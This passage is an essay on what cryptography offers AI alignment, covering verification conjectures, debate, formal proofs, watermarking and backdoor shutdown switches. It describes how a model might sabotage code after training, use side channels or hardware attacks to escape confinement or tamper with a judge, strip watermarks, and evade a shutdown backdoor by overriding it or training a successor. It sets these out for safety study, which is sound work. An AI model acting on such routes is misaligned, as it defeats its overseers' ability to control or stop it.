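With n = 20, that is about a million. A network with no bad outputs would be an extraordinary coincidence unless something about its weights explained it. Christiano conjectures that such an explanation always exists and is short enough for an efficient program to check. It would show with about 99% confidence that the network was not random.

Aaronson is sceptical, because a network might lack bad outputs for some inscrutable reason. He and John Dunbar have worked out which networks the question makes sense for. With some common designs, a random network gives almost the same output for every input, so the calculation above does not apply. If the conjecture is false, some networks may be safe even though nobody can feasibly prove it.

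### The system itself may be the adversary

In the usual encryption game, the people who run the scheme are honest and the adversary is someone else. A developer worried about deception must consider that the AI system under analysis may be the adversary. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* compares this with computer security, where defenders also face intelligent opponents who look for any flaw. An AI system might be cleverer than the people who built it.

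Christiano sees some hope here, because a developer may be able to avoid creating an adversary at all. If a program he had written were searching for ingenious ways to kill him, he would think he had made an avoidable mistake. Critics replied that such behaviour is the default result of optimising strongly for almost any goal. A defender of Christiano pointed out that most possible bridge designs would collapse, yet real bridges rarely do. A critic answered that engineers can sketch a bridge that will stand, while nobody can yet sketch an AI system that will reliably stay under control. The critic's argument is the stronger one so far, since even Nayebi's theorem on corrigibility does not show how to train a corrigible assistant.

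Still, cryptographers have long studied adversaries inside a protocol, such as the lying prover in an interactive proof, and the alignment method called debate applies this idea to AI systems. But soundness proofs assume that the prover can influence the verifier only by sending messages.

Demski distinguishes two dangers. "Cartesian daemons" would misbehave through their normal outputs, for instance by writing good code in training and sabotaged code later. "Non-Cartesian daemons" would act outside the interface that their developers intended, for instance by developing a Rowhammer attack during training to raise their score, or by using a security hole to reach other machines. Demski borrows both terms from another researcher.

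Non-Cartesian daemons are the AI counterpart of a side channel, because both bypass the interface that a proof describes. A debater that could alter the judge's recorded verdict would not need a good argument, and the theorems about debate would not cover this attack. The AI version may be harder to contain because a capable model could search for a way out, whereas a smart card does not try to leak its key through its power use. Demski considers hardware manipulation important but proposes research that concentrates on normal outputs. Developers would need separate evidence that their computers confine the model, and the work on side channels suggests that this evidence has to be about particular machines.

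### Learning from failures that people survive

TLS went through several rounds of proof, attack and repair, and users could install a patch after each attack. But developers might not get a second chance if a sufficiently capable AI system escaped control. Cryptographers also took about a decade after 1982 to settle on the strong definition of security against chosen-ciphertext attacks. One commenter guessed that designing the cipher AES took perhaps a tenth of the effort that people had already spent learning to recognise a good cipher.

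The essay *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues that people have had thousands of years to learn how human intelligence goes wrong and still have not worked out how to get along, while AI changes much faster. A partly correct definition could even do harm if it made developers confident enough to deploy a system they would otherwise have held back.

Christiano replies that researchers can find many failures on paper. Thinking of one way a method could fail is often quicker than measuring how it behaves, and a simple imaginary case can rule it out. In cryptography, for example, Rogaway broke the NSA's dual counter mode in less than a day, and Rackoff found the flaw in the 1995 definition of session-key security by inventing a protocol. Some people also never recovered from cryptographic failures. The Soviet agents whom the Venona project exposed could not take back their messages, and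 nobody today can recall traffic that an eavesdropper has recorded.

These examples weaken the contrast, but they also show that alignment lacks a formal definition. Rogaway knew what counted as a break because authenticated encryption had one. Without one, alignment researchers may disagree about whether an imagined failure is plausible or even counts as a failure.

Developers can also learn from weaker models, whose failures people will probably survive. Aaronson explains why success with those models may not carry over to stronger ones. Any model that a reputable company releases will presumably have said in testing that it wants to be helpful and would never assist with biological weapons. But those answers may be insincere, and the model may later act differently in situations unlike those in its training. Aaronson would like theorems about how models behave in such situations, but few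 exist. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* also rejects the plan of building an expert AI researcher and having it solve alignment. Such a system could speed up proofs and attacks, but people would still have to judge whether its definition of alignment was the one they wanted.

### Whether formal assurance is possible at all

Some sceptics think that nobody could ever prove an AI system aligned, however much theory improved. One argument comes from computability theory, where Henry Rice proved in the 1950s that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given nontrivial property. Nayebi's undecidability theorem for corrigibility is of the same type.

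This argument proves less than it seems to, because a developer needs only one useful system and a proof about it, not a method that works for every program. Programmers can prove that a particular sorting program works, although no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program sorts correctly. The proof may also be conditional. *Why theorems a brief defence* would accept switching on an AI system that was safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture (unproved) is true, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Most security proofs are also conditional, though few of their assumptions have had as much scrutiny as Goldbach's conjecture.

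A more serious argument is that no proof can cover everything an AI system might encounter. The researcher who objected to Christiano's stories considers it nearly impossible to prove, without assumptions about the circumstances, that a safeguard will never fail. For example, proving that a system could never exploit an unknown flaw in somebody else's database would require a full description of that database. Schneier (2026) writes in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI* that he has argued since 2000 that cryptography cannot secure modern networks. Even if its mathematics is sound, cryptography does little to stop viruses, identity theft or attacks that overload a website.

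In another online discussion, *a brief case for theorems*, one participant could not think of any area of security, from burglar alarms to nuclear launch codes, where formal proofs were very helpful. Another replied that secure computer systems and cryptography rely on them. Proofs have helped most where people could state a narrow property precisely, and the best answer to the sceptics is that people can still state many such properties for AI.

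For example, some researchers propose that a DNA-synthesis machine should refuse to run without a proof that its product is safe. "Safe for humans" is about as hard to define as "aligned". The machine could instead accept only orders signed by an approved laboratory. A proof that it does so could use the standard definition of a secure signature and a verified program, and would hold no matter how capable the AI system sending the order was. The signature requirement would not stop a laboratory from signing a dangerous order or an intruder from tampering with the machine.

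Aaronson's watermark for text written by language models is another example. Suppose a model has to choose between two equally likely words. Instead of choosing at random, it uses a bit computed from the preceding words and a secret key. Without the key, nobody can feasibly distinguish these bits from coin tosses, so the text is as good as before. Somebody with the key can recompute the bits and compare them with the words chosen. After 100 choices, all of them will match in watermarked text, compared with about 50 in other text. The chance of all 100 matching by accident is 2^−100. The full scheme also handles words that are not equally likely. A student can still remove the watermark by asking for an essay in French and translating it into English. Aaronson would like a watermark on the ideas themselves, but nobody has settled how to define one.

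Aaronson sees a similar gap in using a backdoor as an emergency stop. Developers might build a model to shut down when given a secret phrase that even the model could not feasibly find by examining its own weights. Cryptographers have argued that this is possible for some kinds of model, though others have since found technical problems with their work. But even without finding the phrase, a model might get around the backdoor by adding a program that overrides any shutdown, or by training a successor without the backdoor. Aaronson therefore asks how to define a backdoor that a model could not remove without also losing capabilities useful to it.
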